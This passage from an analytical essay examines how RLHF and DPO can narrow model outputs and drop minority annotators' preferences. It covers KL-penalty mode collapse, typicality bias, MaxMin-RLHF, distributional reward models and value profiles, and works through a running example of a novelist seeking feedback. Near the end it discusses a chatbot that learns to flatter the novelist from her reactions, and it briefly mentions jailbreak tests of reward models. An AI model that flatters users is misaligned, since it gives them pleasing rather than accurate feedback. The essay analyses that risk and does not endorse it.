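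$$\sum_y \pi(y)\left[\frac{r(y)}{\beta}-\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

Because $r/\beta$ is the logarithm of $e^{r/\beta}$, the two terms in the brackets combine into one:

$$-\sum_y \pi(y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

This is almost a Kullback-Leibler divergence with a minus sign in front. The only obstacle is that the quantities $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$ don't add up to 1. Dividing each of them by their total, $Z$, fixes that and merely adds a constant to the objective. The best model is then the one with the smallest divergence from

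$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

A divergence is zero when two models are identical and positive otherwise, so $\pi^*$ is the solution. Its probability for each response is the reference model's probability multiplied by $e^{\text{score}/\beta}$, then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

A small $\beta$ therefore makes the multipliers more extreme. Some papers use the inverse convention, in which a large value has this effect. For example, the $\lambda$ in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) grows as $\beta$ shrinks.

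For any two replies, $Z$ cancels out:

$$\frac{\pi^*(E)}{\pi^*(F)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(E)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(F)}\times e^{(r(E)-r(F))/\beta}$$

E and F can also stand for all the encouraging replies and all the frank replies a model might write, as long as the replies within each group score alike.

### From a slight majority to near-certainty

If 60 labels in 100 favour E over F, the gap between the two replies' scores is $\ln 1.5$, and training multiplies the odds of E over F by $1.5^{1/\beta}$. This factor is 1.5 at $\beta=1$, 2.25 at $\beta=0.5$ and about 58 at $\beta=0.1$. The table shows how often the trained model would choose E if it had only these two replies.

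| E's share under the reference model | $\beta=1$ | $\beta=0.5$ | $\beta=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 90% | 93% | 95% | 99.8% |
| 10% | 14% | 20% | 86% |

The labels are the same in every cell. From an even start, training turns a modest majority in the labels into near-certainty once the penalty is weak enough. A lopsided start can have a similar effect even at $\beta=1$.

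The hedged reply M doesn't benefit. Suppose the reference model gives E 50% of the time, M 30% and F 20%, and that everyone ranks M second, so that the fitted scores are 0.27 for E, 0 for M and −0.27 for F. At $\beta=1$, the trained model gives E 59% of the time, M 27% and F 14%. At $\beta=0.1$, it gives E 96% of the time, M 4% and F 0.2%. M and F have both lost most of their share, and the replies are no blander than before.

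But training amplifies whichever reply scores highest, and that can be M. When 45% of annotators favour E, 45% favour F and 10% favour M, M scores about 0.20 points higher than either E or F. At $\beta=0.1$, training raises M's share of replies from 30% to 76%, so most novelists would receive a reply that one annotator in ten thought best.

If the camps are exactly equal and both rank M last, E and F have the same score, so training multiplies their probabilities by the same factor. They keep their starting ratio of 5 to 2 at every $\beta$, while M becomes less likely. But a 51–49 split gives E a scoring lead of 0.04. If E and F start out equally likely, that small lead raises E to 98% at $\beta=0.01$.

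Whether a given $\beta$ is small depends on the scale of the scores. Multiplying both $\beta$ and every score by ten would produce the same model. The values above assume the Bradley-Terry scale, so they don't apply directly to systems that rescale their rewards.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that, with the penalty, every response with some probability under the reference model keeps some probability in the solution, and describes this as preventing mode collapse. The theorem is correct, but it rules out collapse only in a narrow sense, because the remaining probability can be tiny. From an even start at $\beta=0.01$, the 60–40 split leaves F a chance of about one in $4\times10^{17}$, so in practice no novelist would see it.

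The solution applies to each prompt separately, including prompts that request a particular perspective. Suppose a novelist asks for a blunt editor's verdict, and the reference model gives F 95% of the time. If the reward model rewards following the request, F can remain the most common answer. If its scores don't depend on the request and E still scores 0.41 higher, F's share falls to 25% at $\beta=0.1$. Whether a model stays steerable therefore depends partly on whether its reward model's scores reflect such requests.

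### Preference collapse

At $\beta=1$ with an even start, the trained model reproduces the split in the labels. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, treat this as the goal for questions of opinion. Standard training generally doesn't achieve it, even with a reward model that captures the annotators' preferences perfectly, because the result also depends on the reference model's probabilities. This is why the 90% start in the table leads to 93% instead of 60%. In the extreme case, which Xiao and colleagues call preference collapse, a reply that the reference model almost never gives stays rare whatever the labels favour.

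Their remedy removes the reference model from the objective. They looked for a term that, when added to the score, would make the trained model's probabilities match those implied by the scores. The condition takes the form of a differential equation, whose solution, apart from terms that don't affect training, is $-\log\pi(y)$. This acts as a bonus for responses that the model itself finds improbable, and its average is the model's entropy, a standard measure of variety. The new objective and its solution are

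$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(y)-\log\pi(y)\big],\qquad \pi^*(y)=\frac{e^{r(y)}}{\sum_{y'}e^{r(y')}}$$

For E and F alone, this gives 60% and 40%, as intended. With M included and ranked second by everyone, the model would give E about 43% of the time, M a third and F a quarter. M gets a third of the replies although nobody thinks it is the kindest, so matching the reward model is not the same as matching people's first choices.

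The pure version's bonus for improbable text also encourages a model to write nonsense, because most possible strings of words are nonsense. OPT-1.3B, the smaller of the two models that Xiao and colleagues trained, stopped writing natural sentences. The researchers therefore restricted the bonus to text that is reasonably likely under the reference model and kept the usual penalty for everything else.

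They compared this version with standard RLHF by generating two responses to each test prompt and measuring how differently the language model and the reward model divided probability between the two responses. In the main comparisons, the average divergence for Llama-2-7B was 2.23 under standard RLHF and 1.57 under this version. For OPT-1.3B, it fell from 1.16 to 0.68. The trained models were closer to the reward model, but their outputs were less varied, with lower entropy than under standard RLHF in every reported setting.

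The experiments also don't show standard training turning a small majority into a large one. The standard models barely differed from the reference model, with a divergence of 0.05 or less, so most of the mismatch was probably there from the start. The mismatch may also have little to do with opinion. The reference model usually put nearly all the probability on one of the two responses, and Xiao and colleagues suspect this is because the responses differed in length. A text's probability is the product of the probabilities of its words, so any particular long text is much less probable than a typical short one. A model may assign a higher probability to one short frank reply than to one long encouraging reply and still encourage most novelists, because it can word the long reply in so many ways.

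### Whether the objective is built to collapse

Xiao and colleagues attribute the amplification to the penalty. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to the other half of the objective, the average score, and argues that the penalty only limits this effect. The two accounts are compatible, because if E is both the top-scoring reply and the reference model's most probable reply, neither half of the objective favours F.

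GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that the objective itself often causes narrowing, even with good data, unlimited computing power and perfect optimisation. They identify two conditions that lead to it. The first is a weak penalty combined with unequal scores. At $\beta=0.001$, which they describe as commonly used, a score lead of 0.1 makes one response more than $10^{43}$ times as likely as another that was equally likely before training. The second is a set of equally good responses that the reference model produces at very different rates. Training doesn't change the ratios between the probabilities of tied responses, so the rare ones stay rare at every $\beta$.

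The title overstates the result, because the objective can preserve variety outside these conditions. GX-Chen and colleagues derive that two unequal responses become equally likely when $\beta$ equals the gap between their scores divided by the logarithm of their starting ratio. If the reference model gives F nine times as often as E, and 60% of labels favour E, this value is $0.41/\ln 9$, or about 0.18. E becomes more common than F, the minority's reply, only if $\beta$ is below this value. The starting ratios also vary. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that SFT can leave a model either less varied or more varied than the data it imitates.

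An entropy bonus alone does not solve the problem. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that it leads to the same exponential differences when its weight is small. Xiao and colleagues avoid this by fixing the weight at 1, on the scale of the labels.

Researchers disagree about whether a different penalty would help. Xiao and colleagues show that replacing the Kullback-Leibler divergence with others from the same family leaves the reference model's bias in place. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), who study tasks with checkable answers, argue that researchers have overlooked such alternatives for preserving variety. GX-Chen and colleagues analyse one alternative, the forward divergence, which averages over the reference model's responses instead of the trained model's. They conclude that the choice of divergence matters less than $\beta$, the scores and the starting probabilities.

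Their own formula suggests that it can still matter a great deal to a minority. With the forward divergence, the solution is

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\beta\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda-r(y)}$$

where $\Lambda$ is a number, larger than any score, that makes the probabilities add up to 1. For the 60–40 split and an even start, F keeps 11% at $\beta=0.1$, compared with 2% under the usual penalty. At $\beta=0.01$, it keeps about 1%, which thousands of novelists would notice, while the usual penalty makes it vanish. The majority still wins under both penalties, but with the forward divergence the minority's share shrinks roughly in proportion to $\beta$ instead of exponentially.

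GX-Chen and colleagues tested the tied case by training a language model with three billion parameters to answer either 1 or 2, with equal reward for both. Under the usual objective, all but one run ended up giving a single answer. Most settled on 1, which the untrained model already favoured. The ideal solution would have kept the starting ratio between the two answers, so real training evidently narrows models in ways that the theory does not fully explain.

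*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* suggests one reason. When responses either pass or fail, the ideal result as $\beta$ shrinks approaches the reference model with the failures removed and the relative probabilities of the passing responses unchanged. If the network can't represent that result exactly, a small $\beta$ pushes training towards a model that it can represent and that almost always passes, which may be one that repeats a single safe answer. This prediction is qualitative, but it implies that even a perfect tie between E and F might not last.

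GX-Chen and colleagues propose adjusting the scores. Every response above a chosen threshold gets a bonus that exactly offsets its rarity under the reference model, so all of them end up equally likely. To protect F in the novelist's case, the developer would have to set the threshold below F's score. When everyone ranks M second, M scores above F, so the method would also raise M, and each reply would appear a third of the time.

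They also trained a small chatbot on open-ended questions and counted how many functionally different answers it gave. The untrained model averaged 4.0, two standard training methods gave 4.0 and 3.9, and two versions of the adjusted method gave 4.1 and 4.6. With standard errors of about 0.25, only the 4.6 suggests a gain, and the standard methods show no clear loss. A measure of variety in meaning did fall from 0.22 to 0.19 with the standard methods, but it fell about as far with the adjusted method. Actual training runs usually stop well before reaching the mathematical solution, so a model may not become visibly narrower even when that solution is prone to collapse.

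### A preference for familiar text

All of this takes the scores as given. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that the scores themselves favour narrowing, because annotators have a typicality bias. They cite psychological findings that people tend to like what they have met before, and to judge text that is easy to process as truer and better. They model the reward as

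$$r(x,y)=r_{\mathrm{true}}(x,y)+\alpha\,\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)+\epsilon(x)$$

Here $r_{\mathrm{true}}$ is the response's real usefulness, $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias, and $\epsilon$ is noise that depends only on the prompt. The log-probability under a base model (one without post-training) is a proxy for how typical the text is.

Putting this reward into the solution of the training objective shows what the bias does. The multiplier $e^{r/\beta}$ now contains $e^{(\alpha/\beta)\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}$, which is $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ raised to the power $\alpha/\beta$. The noise cancels because it is the same for every response to a prompt. This leaves

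$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\ e^{\,r_{\mathrm{true}}(x,y)/\beta}$$

Any positive $\alpha$ makes the exponent greater than 1, so common responses become more likely and rare ones less likely. Among equally useful responses, training shifts the starting ratios in favor of the most common one.

To estimate $\alpha$, the researchers used HelpSteer, the predecessor of HelpSteer2, which contains ratings of each response's correctness and overall helpfulness. They compared 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings. The response that was more predictable under two large base models also tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimates of $\alpha$ were 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 with GLM-4.5, with standard errors of about 0.07. When the researchers used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for differences in correctness,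 the estimates were 0.46 and 0.49.

Suppose all three replies to the novelist are equally useful, $\alpha$ is 0.57 and $\beta$ is 0.1. The exponent is then 6.7, and the reference model's shares of 50%, 30% and 20% become about 97%, 3% and 0%. The table compares this with the earlier result for labels that split 60–40, also at $\beta=0.1$.

| Reply | Reference model | Split labels, no typicality bias | Typicality bias, no disagreement |
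|---|---|---|---|
| E | 50% | 96% | 97% |
| M | 30% | 4% | 3% |
| F | 20% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

No one could tell the two trained models apart by their replies. In the last column, the annotators agree about everything, and a single annotator with the same bias would have produced the same result. A model can therefore narrow towards typical replies without any pooling. A developer could distinguish the causes by changing the annotators. If 60% of the new annotators favoured F, the first model would switch to giving F about 90% of the time, while the second would not change.

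Typicality bias can also produce the blandness that people attribute to averaging. If the reference model hedged half the time and encouraged the novelist 30% of the time, the same calculation would raise hedging (M) to 97% of replies. This could happen even if no annotator thought hedging was kinder than the alternatives, as long as they found it slightly more familiar. But the typical reply isn't always bland, and in the table it is wholehearted encouragement.

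Recruiting more annotators wouldn't help, because a bias they all share doesn't cancel out. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* makes this point about typicality, noting that even a perfectly estimated reward can preserve the bias. *BA-DPO* (2026) reports consistent results for other shared biases. Its experiments used simulated annotators with known biases and the real annotators of MultiPref, whose labels reflected the length and formatting of responses. DPO absorbed the shared bias in every setting tested.

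### Whether likelihood measures typicality

The shares of 97%, 3% and 0% are only illustrative, because the researchers estimated $\alpha$ from the average log-probability per token (a word or piece of a word), while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response. It is safer to calculate in the units of the estimate. With Llama, a response that was one standard deviation more predictable than its rival had 1.42 times the odds of the higher helpfulness rating. At $\beta=0.1$, training would multiply that response's probability relative to its rival's by $1.42^{10}$, or about 33. This is still a strong effect, if the estimate reflects a preference for familiar text.

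The positive $\alpha$ may partly reflect a preference for quality rather than familiarity. A base model's probabilities reflect how usual a text is in its training data, but they also depend on whether the text is fluent, coherent and relevant to the prompt, which annotators have good reason to value. The researchers held only correctness fixed, although HelpSteer also contains ratings of coherence, complexity and verbosity. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) cites earlier findings that the quality of generated text falls at both ends of the likelihood range. An annotator who merely disliked garbled replies would therefore produce a positive $\alpha$ without preferring a familiar good reply to an unfamiliar good one.

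Length also complicates the measure. The first words of a text are hard to predict, and they make up more of the average in a short text. When Nik Khah and Bahreini scored stories without giving the scoring model the prompt, the one-word story "Silence" averaged 6.2 on their scale of surprise, compared with about 2 for ordinary stories. Supplying the prompt first reduced the problem. The formula in *Verbalized Sampling* also takes the prompt into account, but some effect of length may remain. Annotators also often have preferences about length that are unrelated to familiarity.

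A second test in *Verbalized Sampling* adds little evidence. It measured how often five base models gave the higher probability to the preferred response in four datasets. The rates ranged from about 52% to 62%, where chance is 50%. Better writing in the preferred responses could explain a gap of that size, and GPT-4 rather than people labeled one of the datasets.

AI models now supply many preference labels, so their preferences matter too. Nik Khah and Bahreini asked two families of small models, at each stage of training, which of two stories was better. One family slightly preferred the more predictable story even before post-training, and the other did not. Post-training made the models' own stories more predictable but barely changed their preferences as judges. By the researchers' best estimates, no trained judge's preference for predictable stories grew by as much as one percentage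 point, although with only ten writing prompts they could not rule out growth of about five points on the most unequal pairs. The result doesn't contradict the estimate from human ratings, because these were models judging fiction, but it suggests that developers can't assume the same $\alpha$ for every source of labels.

In a cleaner test, people would choose between two versions of the same frank reply, equally clear and long, one in stock phrases and the other in fresher language. A consistent preference for the stock phrases would be typicality bias in the strict sense. The HelpSteer estimate makes such a preference plausible, but it remains uncertain how strong the preference is and therefore how much narrowing it could cause.

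## Experiments that change how labels are pooled

Annotators' shared taste for familiar text could narrow a model even if they all agreed, so a narrow model doesn't prove that pooling does harm. A more direct test keeps the prompts, responses and annotators the same, varies how the labels are pooled, and compares the resulting models. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* left this test of reward models to others. Few researchers have attempted it, and most of them used simulated annotators.

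### Merging the same ratings in five ways

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, by Ali, Zhao and colleagues, came closest to this design with real people. Its 1,095 participants, from the United States and Germany, rated chatbot replies to prompts about gender on a five-point scale for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. An uncensored model wrote the replies, so some were vile. About three people rated each of the 1,761 replies, and their ratings differed in 85% of cases, counting even a gap between "agree" and "strongly agree".

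The researchers built five training sets from the toxicity ratings and used DPO to train seven open models of 1 to 14 billion parameters on each set. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini then scored the toxicity of the trained models' replies from 0 to 1.

| How the researchers merged the ratings | Average change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Kept every rating | −0.242 |
| Averaged the ratings of each reply | −0.229 |
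| Took a majority vote | −0.158 |
| Kept one rating per reply, chosen at random | −0.146 |
| Kept only replies with unanimous ratings | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that voting and consensus filters weaken training by suppressing minority perspectives, but the amount of information each method keeps explains how the methods ranked at least as well. Keeping one random rating per reply gives every view its proportionate share of the labels, yet it worked no better than voting. It also uses only about a third of the ratings, and the unanimous set probably had fewer than 300 replies. The extended version of *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) adds that the researchers broke tied votes at random. With three raters and five possible answers, ties are common, so the majority vote was often a random pick too.

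Keeping every rating is also a form of pooling, because DPO received the ratings without any record of who gave them. The experiment therefore compares several kinds of pooling. Averaging, the kind people worry about most, did almost as well as keeping every rating.

The study can't show whether a minority's idea of toxicity survived, because GPT-4o-mini scored every model by a single standard. Two human experts agreed with its scores about 85% of the time on a sample of 50 replies. But a model could have learned only the majority's idea of toxicity and still scored well.

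The same problem affects Ali and colleagues' experiment, which varied who supplied the ratings. They trained models on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups, so the amount of data could not explain the differences. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than models trained on men's. On emotional awareness, models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher than models trained on conservatives', and models trained on White participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher than models trained on Black participants'.

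These differences are small but statistically reliable, and they show that the choice of annotators affects what a model learns. They don't show that liberals or White participants produce more emotionally aware models. Conservative and Black participants had been more likely to call the original replies emotionally aware, so GPT-4o-mini's judgments may simply be closer to the other groups' standard. The researchers would have had to ask members of each group to find out whether that group's model served them better. Each group was also far from unanimous, scoring between 0.33 and 0.44 on a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

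Ali and colleagues also reduced the detail in the toxicity ratings. The five-point scale lowered toxicity by 0.242, a three-point version by 0.225, and a two-point version by 0.198. This suggests models learn something from how strongly people feel. However, the two-point version left out neutral ratings, so it again had less data.

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a paper on training chatbots already in public use, reports a similar comparison for models that predict which reply people find more engaging. Three annotators judged each pair of replies. Models trained on all the conflicting labels, or on one random label per pair, still did well on pairs where all three annotators agreed. Evidently, disagreement in the training data doesn't stop a model from learning the preferences people share. But a test on unanimous pairs contains no minority views, so it can't show whether the models lost them.

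### Merged labels as examples in a prompt

A language model can also learn from labelled examples in its prompt, without further training. *Aggregation Artifacts in Subjective Tasks Collapse Large Language Models' Posteriors* (Chochlakis, Potamianos and colleagues, 2024) swapped one person's labels in the prompt for merged ones while keeping everything else the same. In the main experiment, the researchers gave six models 45 short texts that annotators had labelled either with emotions or with moral concerns such as care, equality and authority. The labels came from one of 11 annotators or from a majority vote. Each model then labelled new texts, and the researchers measured how closely its labels matched those from the same source as its examples.

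The models learned merged labels less well than most individuals' labels, and the merged labels ranked at the 22nd percentile on average. On moral concerns, three of the six models matched the merged labels worse than they matched any of the five annotators' labels.

Chochlakis and colleagues think the reason is that merged labels are inconsistent, because different annotators win the vote on different texts. In the merged examples, encouragement might be labeled kind for one manuscript and frankness labeled kind for a very similar one. A model that finds no rule in the examples falls back on the concept of kindness it already had. This would be a real problem with merging, but a different one from averaging. The researchers note that the merged labels in their prompts usually matched at least one individual annotator's.

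The models often matched unusual annotators better than typical ones. The researchers calculated 24 correlations between an annotator's closeness to the majority and how well the models performed or improved with that annotator's labels. Seventeen were negative, though only six of those were statistically significant. One annotator applied the authority label to any text that mentioned an authority figure. After seeing that annotator's examples, the models predicted the label better in 11 of 12 tests. This suggests that an idiosyncratic reading can be easy to learn if the annotator applies it consistently.

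All six models had been through RLHF, so training on human preferences had not limited them to reproducing majority views. But the result is tentative, because each test used at most 100 texts and the preference for unusual annotators became unclear when the prompts included written reasoning. Voting also removes any emotion that only one of three annotators noticed, and the resulting lists of labels may be harder to match simply because they are shorter.

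Merging also explains only part of the models' difficulty. A much smaller network, trained on merged labels in the ordinary way, predicted them far better than any of the six language models, so merged labels must contain a pattern that a model can learn from enough examples.

### Groups with known preferences

It is easier to tell whether pooling has preserved a minority's preferences if researchers know those preferences in advance. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) used GPT-4 to simulate annotators from two groups with different, known tastes. It trained a single reward model on the pooled labels and varied the relative size of the groups.

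| Majority annotators per minority annotator | Majority's choices predicted correctly | Minority's choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (equal groups) | 67% | 70% |
| 2 | 73% | 49% |
| 6 | 72% | 45% |
| 10 | 72% | 42% |

These results link a minority's loss to pooling more clearly than any of the experiments with real annotators do. Most of the loss has occurred by the time the minority's share falls to a third of the annotators, when the reward model predicts the minority's choices no better than chance. The model's accuracy on the majority's choices rises, so it is learning the majority's preferences rather than a blend of both groups'.

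In *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) simulated 60 raters in three groups of 20. They programmed one group to prefer replies of 20 to 35 words, another to prefer 60 to 90 words, and the third to prefer technical replies of 40 to 60 words. Raters followed their group's preference 80% to 85% of the time. A reward model trained on all the raters' labels predicted 46.9% of choices correctly, while separate models for three clusters of raters predicted 67.9%.

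The researchers attribute the difference to a majority that dominates the pooled model, by which they mean the group it served best, but the groups were equal in size. Guessing would be right half the time, so the pooled model seems to have learned almost nothing. It had 768 input features and only about 730 comparisons to learn from, so it might have done better with more data. The separate models also had an advantage, because the system knew which cluster's model to use for each rater. The simulation shows that pooling can fail when groups want incompatible things, but it doesn't show how often real annotators are divided in this way, because the researchers programmed the division.

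*MaxMin-RLHF* also proposes a remedy, which requires the developer to record which labels came from the same person. It starts with several reward models and assigns each annotator to the one that best predicts that annotator's labels. It then retrains each reward model on its own annotators, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. With 60 simulated users from two groups, it had sorted everyone correctly after four rounds. The language model then trains on

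$$\max_\pi\ \min_u\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r_u(y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big]$$

where $r_u$ is the reward model of group $u$. At each step, training improves the model for whichever group it currently serves worst.

In a small test, 80% of simulated annotators wanted positive film reviews and did not care about length, while the other 20% wanted short reviews and did not care about tone. Ordinary RLHF produced positive, long reviews, and the new method produced positive, short ones. This was an easy case because a review can be both positive and short. In a larger test with conflicting tastes, the researchers compared each method's replies with the original model's. The new method won 60% of comparisons by the minority's standard, while ordinary RLHF with a two-to-one majority won 44%. With only 50 test prompts, each figure could easily be off by seven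 points.

For the novelist, the method could produce the reply that people fear from pooling. If each camp values its own favourite at 1, the other camp's at 0 and the hedged reply M at 0.6, always giving M is best for the worst-served camp. The method would mix E and F only if both camps valued M at less than half as much as their favourite.

Later work has focused on the method's practical problems. *MPO* (2025) describes it as unstable and compute-intensive because it needs several reward models and a further round of reinforcement learning. The paper proposes training for each preference separately and combining the results afterwards. Brodkey and colleagues' method for overlapping groups addresses a similar problem.

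### Scores with a spread

Siththaranjan and colleagues, who proved that ordinary reward models rank responses as a Borda count would, designed an alternative that keeps some record of disagreement. Distributional preference learning gives each response a range of possible scores instead of a single one. In the simplest version, response $y$ has an average score $\mu(y)$ and a spread $s(y)$, and the chance that an annotator prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

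$$P(y_1\succ y_2)=\Phi\left(\frac{\mu(y_1)-\mu(y_2)}{\sqrt{s(y_1)^2+s(y_2)^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. If 60% of annotators prefer E to F, the fraction must equal about 0.25. A small gap with small spreads would fit, and so would a large gap with large spreads. The model has to settle which is right from how E and F fare against other responses.

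The researchers tested the method on a dataset in which annotators had chosen the more helpful response in half of the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. They removed the record of which instruction applied, then measured how much of the variation in scores came from the responses themselves rather than from hidden differences between labels. The responses explained 89% of the variation for the helpfulness labels alone and 77% for the harmlessness labels alone, but only 53% for the mixture. The method therefore detected a hidden influence on the labels without using any record of the instructions.

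They also tested the reward models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The table includes a second version of the method, which assigns probabilities to a fixed list of scores.

| Labels and scoring | Prefers the harmful answer to a jailbreak | Picks the more helpful response to ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only, ordinary score | 52.4% | 72.6% |
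| Harmlessness only, ordinary score | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, ordinary score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, average of the distribution | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Both, pessimistic score | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Pooling real human labels made the model worse here. The ordinary model trained on both sets was about four points worse at judging helpfulness than the specialist, and it preferred the harmful answer for a quarter of the jailbreaks. Ali and colleagues found a similar loss when they merged two criteria. Training on toxicity and emotional awareness together reduced toxicity by 0.159, compared with 0.243 when training on toxicity alone, while emotional awareness improved by about the same amount either way.

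The pessimistic score recovered part of the loss. It rates each response at the 1st percentile of its possible scores, which penalises responses rated high under one set of labels and low under the other. The distribution alone was not enough, since scoring responses by its average let through more jailbreaks than the ordinary score did.

Caution makes sense for jailbreaks, but on the novelist's question it can favor the hedged reply, M, because nobody feels strongly about it. Suppose E has an average score of 1 and a spread of 1, while M averages 0.5 with a spread of 0.2. The pessimistic scores are about −1.3 for E and 0.03 for M, so M wins despite its lower average.

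The spread also doesn't show why people disagree, and Ghafouri and colleagues warn that methods that preserve disagreement can wrongly count unstable answers as a diversity of values. The jailbreak test mixed two instructions that the researchers already knew about, whereas the novelist's annotators would apply different ideas of kindness to the same instruction.

### Written descriptions of what raters value

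Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, tried to recover what individual raters care about. A language model used some of a person's past ratings to write a value profile, a short description of the values behind those ratings. The profile of an annotator who favours the frank reply might include the belief that false hope does lasting harm. A second model used the profile to predict how the same person, whom it had not encountered in training, had rated other items.

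The researchers measured how much each kind of information about a person improved these predictions. On the four largest of their six datasets, the profiles kept more than 70% of the benefit of seeing the person's actual ratings. Demographic details usually helped very little, except in a survey of American political opinions, where party affiliation was highly informative.

Sorensen and colleagues then looked for a small number of profiles that could stand in for everyone's. They gave the predicting model 100 candidate profiles, picked the set that best predicted people's ratings, and assigned each person to the closest profile in that set. This works even if no two people have rated the same item. Two profiles kept 60% of the useful information about raters in DICES, the dataset of chatbot safety judgements, and 51% in the political survey. Eight profiles predicted ratings roughly as well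 as an individual profile for each person.

Eight profiles kept much less of the information in the other two large datasets, which covered hate speech and moral judgements. People may disagree in more ways about those subjects, or the method may have missed the best groups. Sorensen's doctoral dissertation, *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models* (2025), calls the clusters far more predictive than demographic groupings of the same size. This suggests that a developer who wants to preserve different readings should group annotators by how they judge rather than by demographics.

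The evidence is thinnest for preference labels. PRISM was the only one of the six datasets in which people chose between chatbot replies, and it had about 8,000 ratings from 1,400 people, roughly six each. The researchers found the results too noisy to rely on. They also predicted ratings and did not train a chatbot to reply differently. Their 70% is a share of what a model could learn from someone's past ratings, and what it could learn may be a small part of all the variation between people.

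### How much of the loss comes from pooling

In the *MaxMin-RLHF* simulation, pooling accounts for all of the minority's loss. Accuracy in predicting the minority's choices fell from 70% to 49% when the other group became twice as large, and nothing else in the design changed. With real annotators, the largest loss researchers can trace to pooling comes from merging different criteria, as in the helpfulness and harmlessness labels. No one has yet measured the loss when annotators apply the same instruction but consistently interpret a value concept in different ways.

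The experiments give little evidence that pooling produces bland averages. In the simulations, the pooled model either followed the majority or learned almost nothing. With real toxicity ratings, averaging did little harm. The clearest ways to get a hedged reply were two methods meant to handle disagreement better, protecting the worst-served group and scoring pessimistically. However, none of these studies included a middle reply like M and checked whether a pooled model preferred it, so they can't rule out that a compromise would win.

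In a better experiment, researchers would choose annotators who give the same answers when asked twice and sort them by whether they prefer encouragement or frankness. They would train a separate model on each camp's labels and others on mixtures in different proportions, using the same total number of labels for each model. Members of both camps would then judge the models' replies to new prompts, including requests for the other camp's style. Keeping the number of labels equal would prevent the amount of data from affecting the result, as it may have in Ali and colleagues' study. Using judges from both camps would avoid rating the models by only one camp's preferences.

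### Personal models or a shared one

If pooling loses what people disagree about, developers could instead let each user's model learn that user's preferences, as Gârbacea argues they should. A personal model could serve people with unusual preferences without making anyone else's experience worse, at least in matters such as tone, length and technical detail. Gârbacea reports that personalised models outperformed ordinary ones by 15% to 30% on the LaMP benchmark.

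One objection to personalisation is that most people provide too little data. Gârbacea replies that small add-ons to a shared model take little computing power to run, and that a few examples can be enough to adapt a model to a new user. The point about computing power is convincing, since one graphics processor can already serve thousands of such add-ons. But six ratings in PRISM are a weak guide to what someone thinks kindness requires, particularly if that person would answer differently next week. Pooling helps here because random errors by many people largely cancel out. Clusters are a sensible compromise, since they let a model use the ratings of people who judge similarly to a new user. Eight versions of a model would also be much easier to audit than a billion, which partly answers the worry that personalisation would leave no shared standard for holding companies to account.

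Flattery is a harder problem, because a chatbot that learns from the novelist's reactions may learn to always send the encouraging reply. That reply pleases her in the moment but may not be what she considers kind. Gârbacea discusses related risks, including manipulation and users becoming fixed in their current values, and answers that people also have preferences about their preferences. Many don't want a system that only confirms what they already think, and a chatbot could follow that preference too. But it would have to ask about it, because a thumbs-up on a flattering reply won't reveal it. It might learn more from how the novelist judges replies to other people's manuscripts, where her own hopes aren't at stake.

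Gârbacea also argues that a pooled model manipulates people by pushing everyone towards the majority's preferences. The argument has some merit, but the dangers are not equivalent, because a pooled model has no profile of the novelist's insecurities to exploit.

Some people also have preferences that a chatbot should not satisfy. Gârbacea proposes limits that depend on who would bear the consequences. Users could freely set style and tone, value-laden topics would need safeguards, and factual accuracy and protection from harm would stay the same for everyone. The novelist could then choose how gently the chatbot describes the problem with the middle third of her book, but not whether the description is accurate. Whether the chatbot volunteers the bad news would probably fall into the middle category, which needs safeguards.

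These limits still require some pooling. If protection from harm must be the same for everyone, someone has to decide what counts as harmful, and people disagree about that too. Gârbacea would leave the decision to an open process that people can challenge. Personal models could therefore let users keep different ideas of kindness, but the developer would still need a rule for combining their ideas of harm.

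## Experiments that track diversity through training

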